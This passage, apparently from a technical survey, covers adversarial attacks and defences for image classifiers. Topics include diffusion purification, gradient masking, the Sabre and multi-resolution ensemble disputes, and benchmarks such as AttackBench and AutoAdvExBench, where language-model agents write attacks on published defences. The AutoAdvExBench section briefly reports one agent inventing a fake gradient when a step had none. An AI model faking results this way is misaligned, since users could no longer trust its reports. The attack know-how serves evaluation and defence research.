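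Kai Wang claims 76.4% after adding a distance-based classifier to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which scored 74.1% in the same tests. The added classifier, like Wang's simpler one, picks the class with the nearest average, but it calculates the averages partly from the other images in the batch. A small change to an image can abruptly move it from one class to another in this calculation. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates the gradients, and therefore computed the attacks on smoother substitutes and added Square Attack. These attacks can miss adversarial examples that a direct attack would find. MeanSparse's apparent gain disappeared in similar circumstances, so Wang's result needs to be tested with an independent adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

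Much new research is done far below these levels, on networks that more groups can train. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares components that designers can add to existing networks. With one of these components, also from 2026, a WideResNet-34-10 reaches 48.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. An improvement at that level may disappear once the network is trained on tens of millions of extra images.

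### ImageNet

The 30 robust classifiers in Bunzel's survey average 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255. The ten most robust average 77.94% accuracy on clean images.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network. They found that small changes to the design and training had a large effect on robustness. The most important change was replacing the network's first stage, a layer that cuts the image into separate patches, with a short series of convolutions. This improved robustness to the L∞ attacks used in training, and even more so to L1 and L2 attacks. To save computation, they started from networks already trained to classify ordinary images and used only two attack steps during adversarial training.

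MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack figure in Bunzel's ImageNet results. Given what happened to it on CIFAR-10, the safer figure to quote is 59.56%, the result for the network it is built on, a large vision transformer called Swin-L. Kai Wang measured 58.3% and 58.5% for two leading ImageNet classifiers, but used only 5,000 images, so the margin of sampling error is about 1.4 points.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) extends adversarial training to web-scale image datasets. Earlier gains from 50 million extra images on CIFAR-10 and from larger networks on ImageNet motivated the work. The main obstacle is the computation that the attacks require. Bartoldson and colleagues note that even moderate robustness on CIFAR-10 takes so much computation that other researchers doubt whether this approach is practical for large vision-language models.

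## Purification and other test-time defences, 2021 onwards

Test-time defences do their extra computation on each image as it arrives, whereas adversarial training does it before the classifier is used. Some adjust the network to the image, but most are purification methods, which clean the image and pass it to a classifier that may have had only ordinary training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke or weakened two early purification methods, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, in 2018. Diffusion models then revived the idea because they produce much better images than earlier generative models. RobustBench's rules exclude most test-time defences because they use randomness or run an optimisation loop at inference, so the evidence about them comes from separate studies.

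### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure, which classifies an image x in three steps. It first adds random noise:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise.

A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise. Finally, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

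For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a is about 0.9. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 41 of the 255 steps. That is about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value, so the noise should mask the perturbation. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes clean and attacked images statistically more alike. But too much noise also erases the object, and in their tests robust accuracy rose and then fell as they added more noise.

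DiffPure adds noise by the same formula as denoised smoothing, but it denoises a single noisy copy of the image over many steps and takes no vote across copies, so it has no proof of robustness.

Nie and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without adversarial examples and defended by DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that used no extra training images had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure scored 67.79% on clean images and 40.93% under attack, where the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison scored about three points lower. Because the attacks took so much computation, they attacked only 512 images per dataset, so the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a sampling margin of about 3.9 points.

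DiffPure was also tested against attacks not used in adversarial training. One of these attacks, StAdv, bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 70.9% under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% under StAdv. A network trained on L∞ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% respectively.

### Why the gradient is hard to get

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons existing attack tools failed: gradients that vanish or explode over the long calculation, the memory it needs, and randomness. Memory was the most immediate problem, because the usual way to compute a gradient requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. In one set of experiments, a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold only 20 steps, far fewer than DiffPure takes.

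Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as an equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. It recomputes the intermediate images as it goes, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately the computer solves both equations.

When they switched to a denoising method that adds no fresh noise, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness protects the classifier, but the result should also have raised doubts about the test, because the attack may have handled randomness badly.

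### The re-evaluations

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients without the adjoint method. Because a diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, they computed the gradient through a copy of the defence with fewer steps, which fits in memory. They called this copy a surrogate process, and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and used EOT, averaging 20 gradients at each step.

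These are the results for DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | How the attacker gets the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats purification as the identity function | 81.45% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method (original claim) | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was the least effective attack here. PGD beat AutoAttack by almost 17 points when both used the surrogate. AutoAttack has a version for randomised classifiers, but according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Nie and colleagues had themselves found cases where it did worse than the standard version.

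The robust accuracy of other purification methods fell further. GDMP, which steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, dropped from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Without the steering, its accuracy was 38.44%, so the steering, which was added for robustness, reduced it. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values with a separate network, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

A surrogate gives only an approximate gradient. Later evaluators computed the exact gradient with gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. This takes more time but much less memory. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure under such an attack, with 100 denoising steps and 90.49% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy is within about a point of Lee and Kim's result, which suggests that their approximation barely weakened the attack.

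### One draw, several draws and a vote

A randomised defence may classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts these mixed results. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 images. The defence classifies 40 of them correctly on 95% of runs, another 30 on 60% of runs, and the last 30 on 20% of runs.

| How the evaluator scores an image | Robust accuracy |
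|---|---|
| One run, which must be correct | 62% |
| Ten runs, which must all be correct | 24% |
| Ten runs, of which at least one must be correct | 97% |
| Majority vote over very many runs | 70% |

The 62% figure is right for an attacker who can submit each image only once and cannot predict the random numbers. If the attacker can keep uploading the same picture until a filter lets it through, 24% is the better figure. The 97% figure applies to an attacker who has to succeed every time, a rule that favours the defence and that Athalye and colleagues used when they attacked random resizing and padding.

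Taking a majority vote over several runs changes the defence. The 30 images classified correctly in 60% of runs now count as safe, but an attacker who knows about the vote will concentrate on them, since a small further drop in that percentage reverses the majority. The defender must also perform every run on each image. In one of Lee and Kim's settings, combining 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same.

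Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, let the attacker know everything except the state of the random number generator. They sometimes fixed the random numbers to find out whether a defence's accuracy came from randomness or from its other components. When a defence is randomised, an evaluator who skips a clean image because one run misclassified it may miss that another run would have classified it correctly.

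### The best case for purification

Even under the stronger attacks, DiffPure let a classifier with practically no robustness of its own classify almost half of the images correctly. It can be added to an existing classifier without retraining, and its clean accuracy of about 90% is higher than that of early PGD training.

Lee and Kim built a stronger version that purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten runs. On CIFAR-10 it reached 55.82% accuracy under PGD, about ten points below adversarial training with the same classifier design. For L2 attacks the gap was under three points. On ImageNet it beat the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested, with 70.74% clean and 42.15% robust accuracy compared with 63.86% and 39.11%.

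The ImageNet result is the strongest evidence for purification, but the attack there took only 20 steps, a tenth of the number used on CIFAR-10. The comparison covers only ResNet-50s, and larger adversarially trained networks have since reached almost 60%. Purification also takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, the eight rounds take 470 denoising steps, so classifying one picture with ten runs takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion model.

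Nie and colleagues had also reported that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim found the opposite. Under their attack, one such classifier had 69.03% accuracy on its own and 58.24% when a diffusion model purified its inputs.

The claim that purification works against any kind of attack has also weakened. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer purification method, reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak. This attack makes smooth, broad changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place, and it is not restricted to an L∞ or L2 budget.

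### Defences that optimise at test time

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that run some iterative procedure on each new input. Some search for a cleaner version of the image by gradient descent, and others adjust the network's weights or inner values. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, except for the defence by Chen and others, which they tested at 2/255:

| Designers | What the defence changes | Claimed | Re-measured | Same network without it | Inference time |
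|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and others | network | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen and others | network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and others | image | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and others | image | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and others | image | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and others | image | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang and others | image | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
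| Mao and others | image | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and others | image | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every defence was less robust than claimed. Five of them were added to adversarially trained networks that already had about 50% to 67% robust accuracy, and none improved it. Only the defence by Yoon and others, a forerunner of DiffPure, gave an undefended network substantial robustness. Lee and Kim later measured almost the same robust accuracy for it, 33.48%, with their own attack.

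The first row is the stable neural ODE, tested on a smaller network than the one on the leaderboard. Its designers had attacked the underlying TRADES network with AutoAttack and tested the full defence on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and it fails on more than half of the images for a network this robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD and kept every final image, successful or not. On 1,000 images, accuracy was 60.9% under the designers' transfer method and 52.2% under this one.

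### Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre, designed by A. F. Diallo and P. Patras. Sabre filters the image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

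Carlini pointed out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that some of the published numbers were impossible. Sabre's reported accuracy was 92.66% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough for an attacker to turn every picture grey. On a speech dataset, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Diallo and Patras had also measured about 30% accuracy for PGD adversarial training on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues' method keeps around 90%. The low baseline made Sabre's lead look larger.

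One line in the evaluation code made Sabre look robust. It wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, which replaced the filter's usable gradient with the identity function's. When Carlini deleted the wrapper, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Diallo and Patras accepted this result but said that the released code had left out a step that rounds the pixel values. They added it, using a function meant to imitate rounding while keeping a gradient. For a scaled pixel value v and a small constant e, the function first computes

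v − [(1 + e) · v − floor(v)] = floor(v) − e · v,

and then adds 1 if the expression in square brackets is at least 0.5. Between jumps, the output falls slightly as v rises, although rounding should make it rise overall. The gradient therefore points in the wrong direction almost everywhere, and PGD moves away from the adversarial examples. This time BPDA was the right tool. Carlini wrapped the rounding in it and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though with a network he had trained himself because the designers had not released theirs.

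The third version, released in late May with a trained network, rounded values inside the filter to eight levels with no smoothing. The gradient was exactly zero, and the defence appeared to have 90% accuracy. Carlini switched off the rounding while computing the attack, switched it back on for the test, and measured 0% accuracy.

In June the designers removed all the rounding and said this fourth version matched their original experiments. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the sign of the step size, so that the attack moved against the gradient, accuracy fell to 4%, worse than random guessing. He could not explain why the gradient pointed backwards, and the designers did not check the adversarial images he sent them.

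Diallo and Patras replied that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, and that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each image. The claim still fails despite both points, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient, and attacks that use it broke all four versions anyway. On the result at 0.5, they agreed that damaging perturbations exist but said that no attack is guaranteed to find them, which amounts to conceding that the 92.66% measured the attack's failure to find them.

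### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence with better evidence behind it. It copies the image at four resolutions, adds noise, small random shifts and colour changes to each copy, and gives all the copies to one network. Classifiers attached to the network's inner layers each produce logits. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used these classifiers because they had found that when an attack causes the final layer to classify a dog as a car, the inner layers often still classify it as a dog.

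A rule called CrossMax combines these logits. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from all the values for that class. Finally it takes a middle value for each class, such as the median. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat has fooled one of three layers:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
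| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Average | 3.7 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −1 | −2 |

With a plain average, one very confident layer changes the answer to dog. CrossMax still answers cat.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign that their network was robust, because attacks on robust networks often produce such changes.

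In November of the same year, Jie Zhang and three others published an attack that cut accuracy to nearly zero, but it contained an error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort describes finding the error by tracking the size of the perturbation in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). Zhang confirmed it in an email dated 10 December 2024.

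The corrected study, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), adds the results of a second team that had been testing the defence separately. The main attack replaces CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation, then tests the image on the real defence. Each of the middle rows adds something to the row above:

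| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, a different loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Both teams' attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues used 100 images per dataset and averaged ten runs, so the final CIFAR-10 figure has a sampling margin of about six points. The gap between that figure and the original claim is far larger.

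They also ran a check that the designers could have run themselves. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to show that the defence was robust.

Fort replied that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a small demonstration version. He tested a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the network and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack, a result he called preliminary. This is higher than 14% but less than half of the 48% first reported. He also argued that some successful attacks had changed what the picture shows. He showed a lecture audience attacked images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same labels as the network,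 road and mountain. Two images and a restricted choice of labels are weak evidence, although Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues saw recognisable changes in some of their adversarial images and none in others.

A successful attack shows that a defence fails only if someone checks that the altered image is within the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to compare them with the originals and run them through the unmodified defence.

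### Oscillatory predictive learning

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claimed 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 without using either adversarial training or purification. Their network replaces ordinary units with oscillators, each pointing in some direction on a circle. Over several steps, neighbouring oscillators pull one another towards agreement, which should undo a disturbance that affects only a few of them. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way. The defence is randomised because the oscillators start from random positions on every run.

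The CIFAR-10 figure would beat the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but it comes only from the designers' own tests. They used AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers with 20 gradients per step, and ran several further checks on the same network, which has 86.81% clean accuracy:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack, randomised version | 76.63% |
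| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues take it as a good sign that Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks and that more PGD steps lowered accuracy. But in the last row, images made on an unrelated, undefended network fooled the oscillators more often than attacks with full access to them, which is the second of the five warning signs from 2018. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further. None of their attacks targets the oscillators specifically, for example by replacing them with something simpler on the backward pass.

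The new network's designers also compare their result with 71.29% for DiffPure under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim had already reduced the robust accuracy of DiffPure with the larger WideResNet-70-16 to 51.13% by using PGD and a better gradient, so beating the AutoAttack figure is weak evidence of an improvement. On the designers' own evidence, the new network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, which is below the existing record.

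## Automated testing of defences, 2025–2026

Nobody will know how robust Habibi and colleagues' oscillators are until someone writes an attack aimed at them. Writing one takes expertise, and experts have time to test only a few of the defences published each year. AutoAttack reduced the need for skill, but testing defences such as DUCAT still required an attack written by hand. Three later projects tried to automate more of the work. AttackBench ranks existing attacks, Auto-ART checks for unreliable gradients, and AutoAdvExBench has language models write new attacks.

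Image classifiers should be well suited to automated testing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the attacker's goal is clear, the perturbation has a numerical limit, and accuracy on a test set measures success. Gradient search also finds worst-case images better than people do. The evaluator mainly has to make sure that the gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples. Yet robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade, and Rando and colleagues say that many evaluations still lack rigour. They expect problems without these advantages to be even harder to evaluate.

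### Ranking the attacks

People who invent an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they choose the networks, the amount of computation and the versions of the older attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient attacks under equal conditions. It tested 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 networks, and then a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks.

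AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. An attack that uses one of each per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. A limit on steps alone would favour attacks that restart or use several passes per step. Once an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench returns only correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack can make no more progress. AttackBench also keeps the adversarial example closest to the original image, because some programs return the last one they found even if an earlier one was closer.

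The score, called optimality, covers all perturbation budgets rather than one. For each attack, AttackBench plots the network's accuracy against the budget and measures the area under the curve. A smaller area means a stronger attack. The comparison is with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. If ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack reduces accuracy to zero, then

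optimality = (clean accuracy · ε₀ − area for this attack) / (clean accuracy · ε₀ − area for the best attack),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that always matches the best one scores 100%, and an attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that any attack found for them are 2, 4, 6 and 8, in steps of 1/255. The attack being scored found perturbations of 2, 6, 6 and 10. If ε₀ is 8, each area is the average perturbation, with anything above 8 counted as 8. The area is 5 for the smallest perturbations and 5.5 for this attack, so the attack's optimality is (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5), or 83%. Its final score is its average optimality over all the networks.

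For L∞ perturbations, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10. For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD tied at 92.9% with DDN, an attack that adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately. These results support AutoAttack's reliance on Auto-PGD. No attack reached 100% in any category, which is a reason to combine several.

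The same attack could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. These are results for Auto-PGD, where the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes:

| Dataset and norm | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% (inventors' code) | 26% (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | one random start or five |
| ImageNet, L2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (inventors' code) | DLR loss or cross-entropy |
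| ImageNet, L∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (inventors' code) | DLR loss or cross-entropy |

The first gap arises partly because the attack, with five starts, uses up its 2,000 passes before it has tried the smaller budgets. It might do much better with more computation. The other two gaps come from default settings. AutoAttack uses both kinds of loss, which gives some protection, but an evaluator who runs a library's Auto-PGD with its default settings could badly overestimate a network's robustness. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises checking an implementation before relying on it. They also keep a public leaderboard and can add a new attack to it without rerunning the old ones.

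The optimality score compares an attack only with the best result among the tested attacks, all of which use gradients, so a high score does not mean that the attack comes close to the true worst case. One of the CIFAR-10 networks uses k-winners-take-all, against which the gradient-free Square Attack had done better than AutoAttack's gradient attacks. On such a network, an attack could score almost 100% and still miss many adversarial examples.

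### Screening for masked gradients

Auto-ART, which Talluri released in April 2026, runs two quick checks on a classifier before attacking it. The first, meant to detect gradient masking, measures the average L2 norm of the loss gradient over a set of images and flags the classifier if the average is above 0.1. Talluri calls this measure FOSC, for first-order stationarity condition.

The second check, the robustness diagnostic index (RDI), needs no attack. It takes the outputs of the layer before the logits and finds the average output for each class, called the class centre. Then

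RDI = (average distance between centres − average distance of images from their own centre) / average distance between centres.

If the centres are 10 units apart on average and images lie 3 units from their own centre, the index is 0.7. Talluri treats anything above that as a sign of high robustness.

Talluri tested both checks on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, labelled here as in the paper:

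| Classifier | FOSC | RDI | Robust accuracy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang 2023, WRN-70 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 70.69% | no |
| Pang 2022, WRN-70 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 71.07% | no |
| Rebuffi 2021, 70-16 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 66.56% | no |
| Gowal 2021, 70-16 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 66.10% | no |
| Gowal 2020, 70-16 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 65.87% | no |
| Rebuffi 2021, 28-10 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 64.58% | no |
| Gowal 2021, 28-10 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 63.38% | no |
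| Xu 2023, WRN-28 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 63.89% | no |
| Sehwag 2021, ResNest | 0.11 | 0.48 | 60.27% | yes |
| Wong 2020, fast training | 0.14 | 0.34 | 43.21% | yes |

The second label is probably wrong, since 71.07% is the leaderboard's figure for ShengYun Peng and colleagues' network of 2023.

The RDI puts 42 of the 45 pairs of classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, is therefore 0.87, although Talluri reports 0.82. The test included only classifiers trained to be robust, but an ordinary network can also keep its classes well apart and still have almost no robustness.

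The evidence for the masking check is weaker. It flagged the two least robust classifiers, and Talluri takes their low accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients. But masking makes measured accuracy too high. A long gradient may mean only that small changes to the input raise the loss quickly, as expected in a weak classifier. Defensive distillation shrank its gradients almost to zero, so it would pass a check that flags only long ones. The check is most needed for defences with parts that have no usable gradient, but Talluri acknowledges that it is less informative for them.

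Auto-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks and tests how much noise changes the gradient. Talluri reports that the full set of checks detected masking in 92% of 12 known cases, which would be 11. However, Talluri chose the 0.1 threshold to reach that rate on the same cases. The claimed thirtyfold speedup is also uncertain, because the paper gives about 360 seconds for a full AutoAttack run in one place and between 1,080 and 5,420 seconds in another. All these results are Talluri's own, and they cover only CIFAR-10.

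### Agents that write their own attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do the whole job of breaking a published defence. The model works as an agent that can read files, write and run code, and use the results to choose its next step.

To collect the defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers from an online preprint archive. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and the language model GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence. The researchers then selected by hand 211 defences that had public code and differed enough from one another. Many versions of adversarial training, for example, differ in ways that don't matter to an attacker.

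Most of the 211 would not run even after several hours of work, usually because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues added 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness. These exercises are published defences rewritten to be as short and clear as possible.

For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and it must return altered versions of those images. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered images, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. The defence counts as broken if this accuracy is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

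This rule puts a perfect score out of reach. The set includes TRADES, which an agent would have to bring below 42.7% accuracy, half its clean accuracy of 85.4%. AutoAttack only reduces a similar network to about 53%. The best agent reduced TRADES to 57.2%, which is a reasonable attack but counts as a failure.

When Carlini and colleagues simply gave a model the paper and the code and asked for an attack, it broke nothing, even in eight attempts. They did better with an agent that works through four steps: get the classifier running as a function of the image, make that function differentiable, try FGSM, and extend it to PGD. These are the numbers of research defences, out of 51, on which each model completed each step:

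| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier runs | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD works | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average accuracy left | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

An agent that returned the images unchanged would leave the classifiers with an average accuracy of 85.8%. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did worse than Anthropic's two Claude models, but they may have needed a differently designed agent.

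The exercises were much easier than the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, or 75%, but only six of the 51 research defences by one count in the paper and nine by another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 research defences. Since the exercises use the same kinds of defence, much of the difference must come from the code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have. Other attempts failed because the models got the mathematics wrong. When a step had no gradient, one agent made up a gradient that was just the sum of the pixel values.

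The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, reports that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there appear to be no published scores for models from 2026. Those models are probably much better at the task, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *ExploitGym*, a test on ordinary software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 known vulnerabilities into working attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120.

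### What an agent's result is worth

Human experts have attacked several of the same defences, so it is possible to check what the agents missed. The networks and test images are not always identical, but the differences are large:

| Defence | No attack | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| Sabre, first version | 99.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Shi and others | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
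| Yoon and others | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

In the first three rows, an agent did almost as well as the experts. The models may have seen some of the published attacks in training, but Carlini and colleagues found that even giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers could easily do it before submitting a paper, and conferences could ask for it. Sabre's designers might have learned this way, before submitting, that their filter added no robustness. When an agent succeeds, a separate program can check the altered images, so nobody has to trust the agent.

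An agent's failure to break a defence is no evidence of robustness, as the last two rows show. A designer who relied on the agents would have reported over 80% accuracy for a defence that experts reduced to about 11%. Many agents also fail before they attack anything. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, so a defence can survive just because its code is old or confusing. Better agents will have this problem less often, but designers could still revise a defence until a particular agent fails to break it, and the result would then depend on that agent's weaknesses. A paper can report the accuracy left after an agent's attack as one more upper bound on robust accuracy, along with the agent's model, the number of attempts and a record of what the agent tried, so that readers can see whether it ever got a working gradient.

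## Attacks outside the standard test

Nearly every robust accuracy given so far applies to one norm and one budget, most often L∞ at 8/255. That limit excludes many changes that people would hardly notice. Shifting an image one pixel sideways can change a value on a sharp black-and-white edge by 255 steps, about 32 times the budget. A slight bend, a tint or a small sticker can also exceed the budget. The L∞-trained network that Nie and colleagues compared with DiffPure lost almost all its accuracy when the attacker bent the image.

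### Nine types of attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers for *MultiRobustBench*, a leaderboard that covers nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types limit the L1, L2 or L∞ norm of the change to the image. StAdv moves each pixel by its own small amount, and the elastic attack smooths these movements so that neighbouring pixels move together. ReColor shifts the colours. Two attacks change the numbers a JPEG file uses to store the image, and the last limits LPIPS, a distance based on how another neural network represents the original and altered images.

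Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divide a classifier's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack. A classifier with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the small network has 60%.

The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was only 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, even the classifier with the best worst-case score must drop to 3.3% accuracy or less under some attack, well below the 10% it would get by guessing. This is partly because the attacks cover a wide range of strengths. The L∞ attacks go up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget, and the L2 attacks go up to 2.5, five times the usual. Some images may no longer show their label after changes that large. Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggested that this happens to a few images even at 8/255.

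Attacks that move pixels did the most damage. The best score under the elastic attack was 38.48, from a network trained on L∞ attacks, and the best under StAdv was 50.35. StAdv and ReColor ran for only 20 steps, so the accuracies used to compute their scores may be too high.

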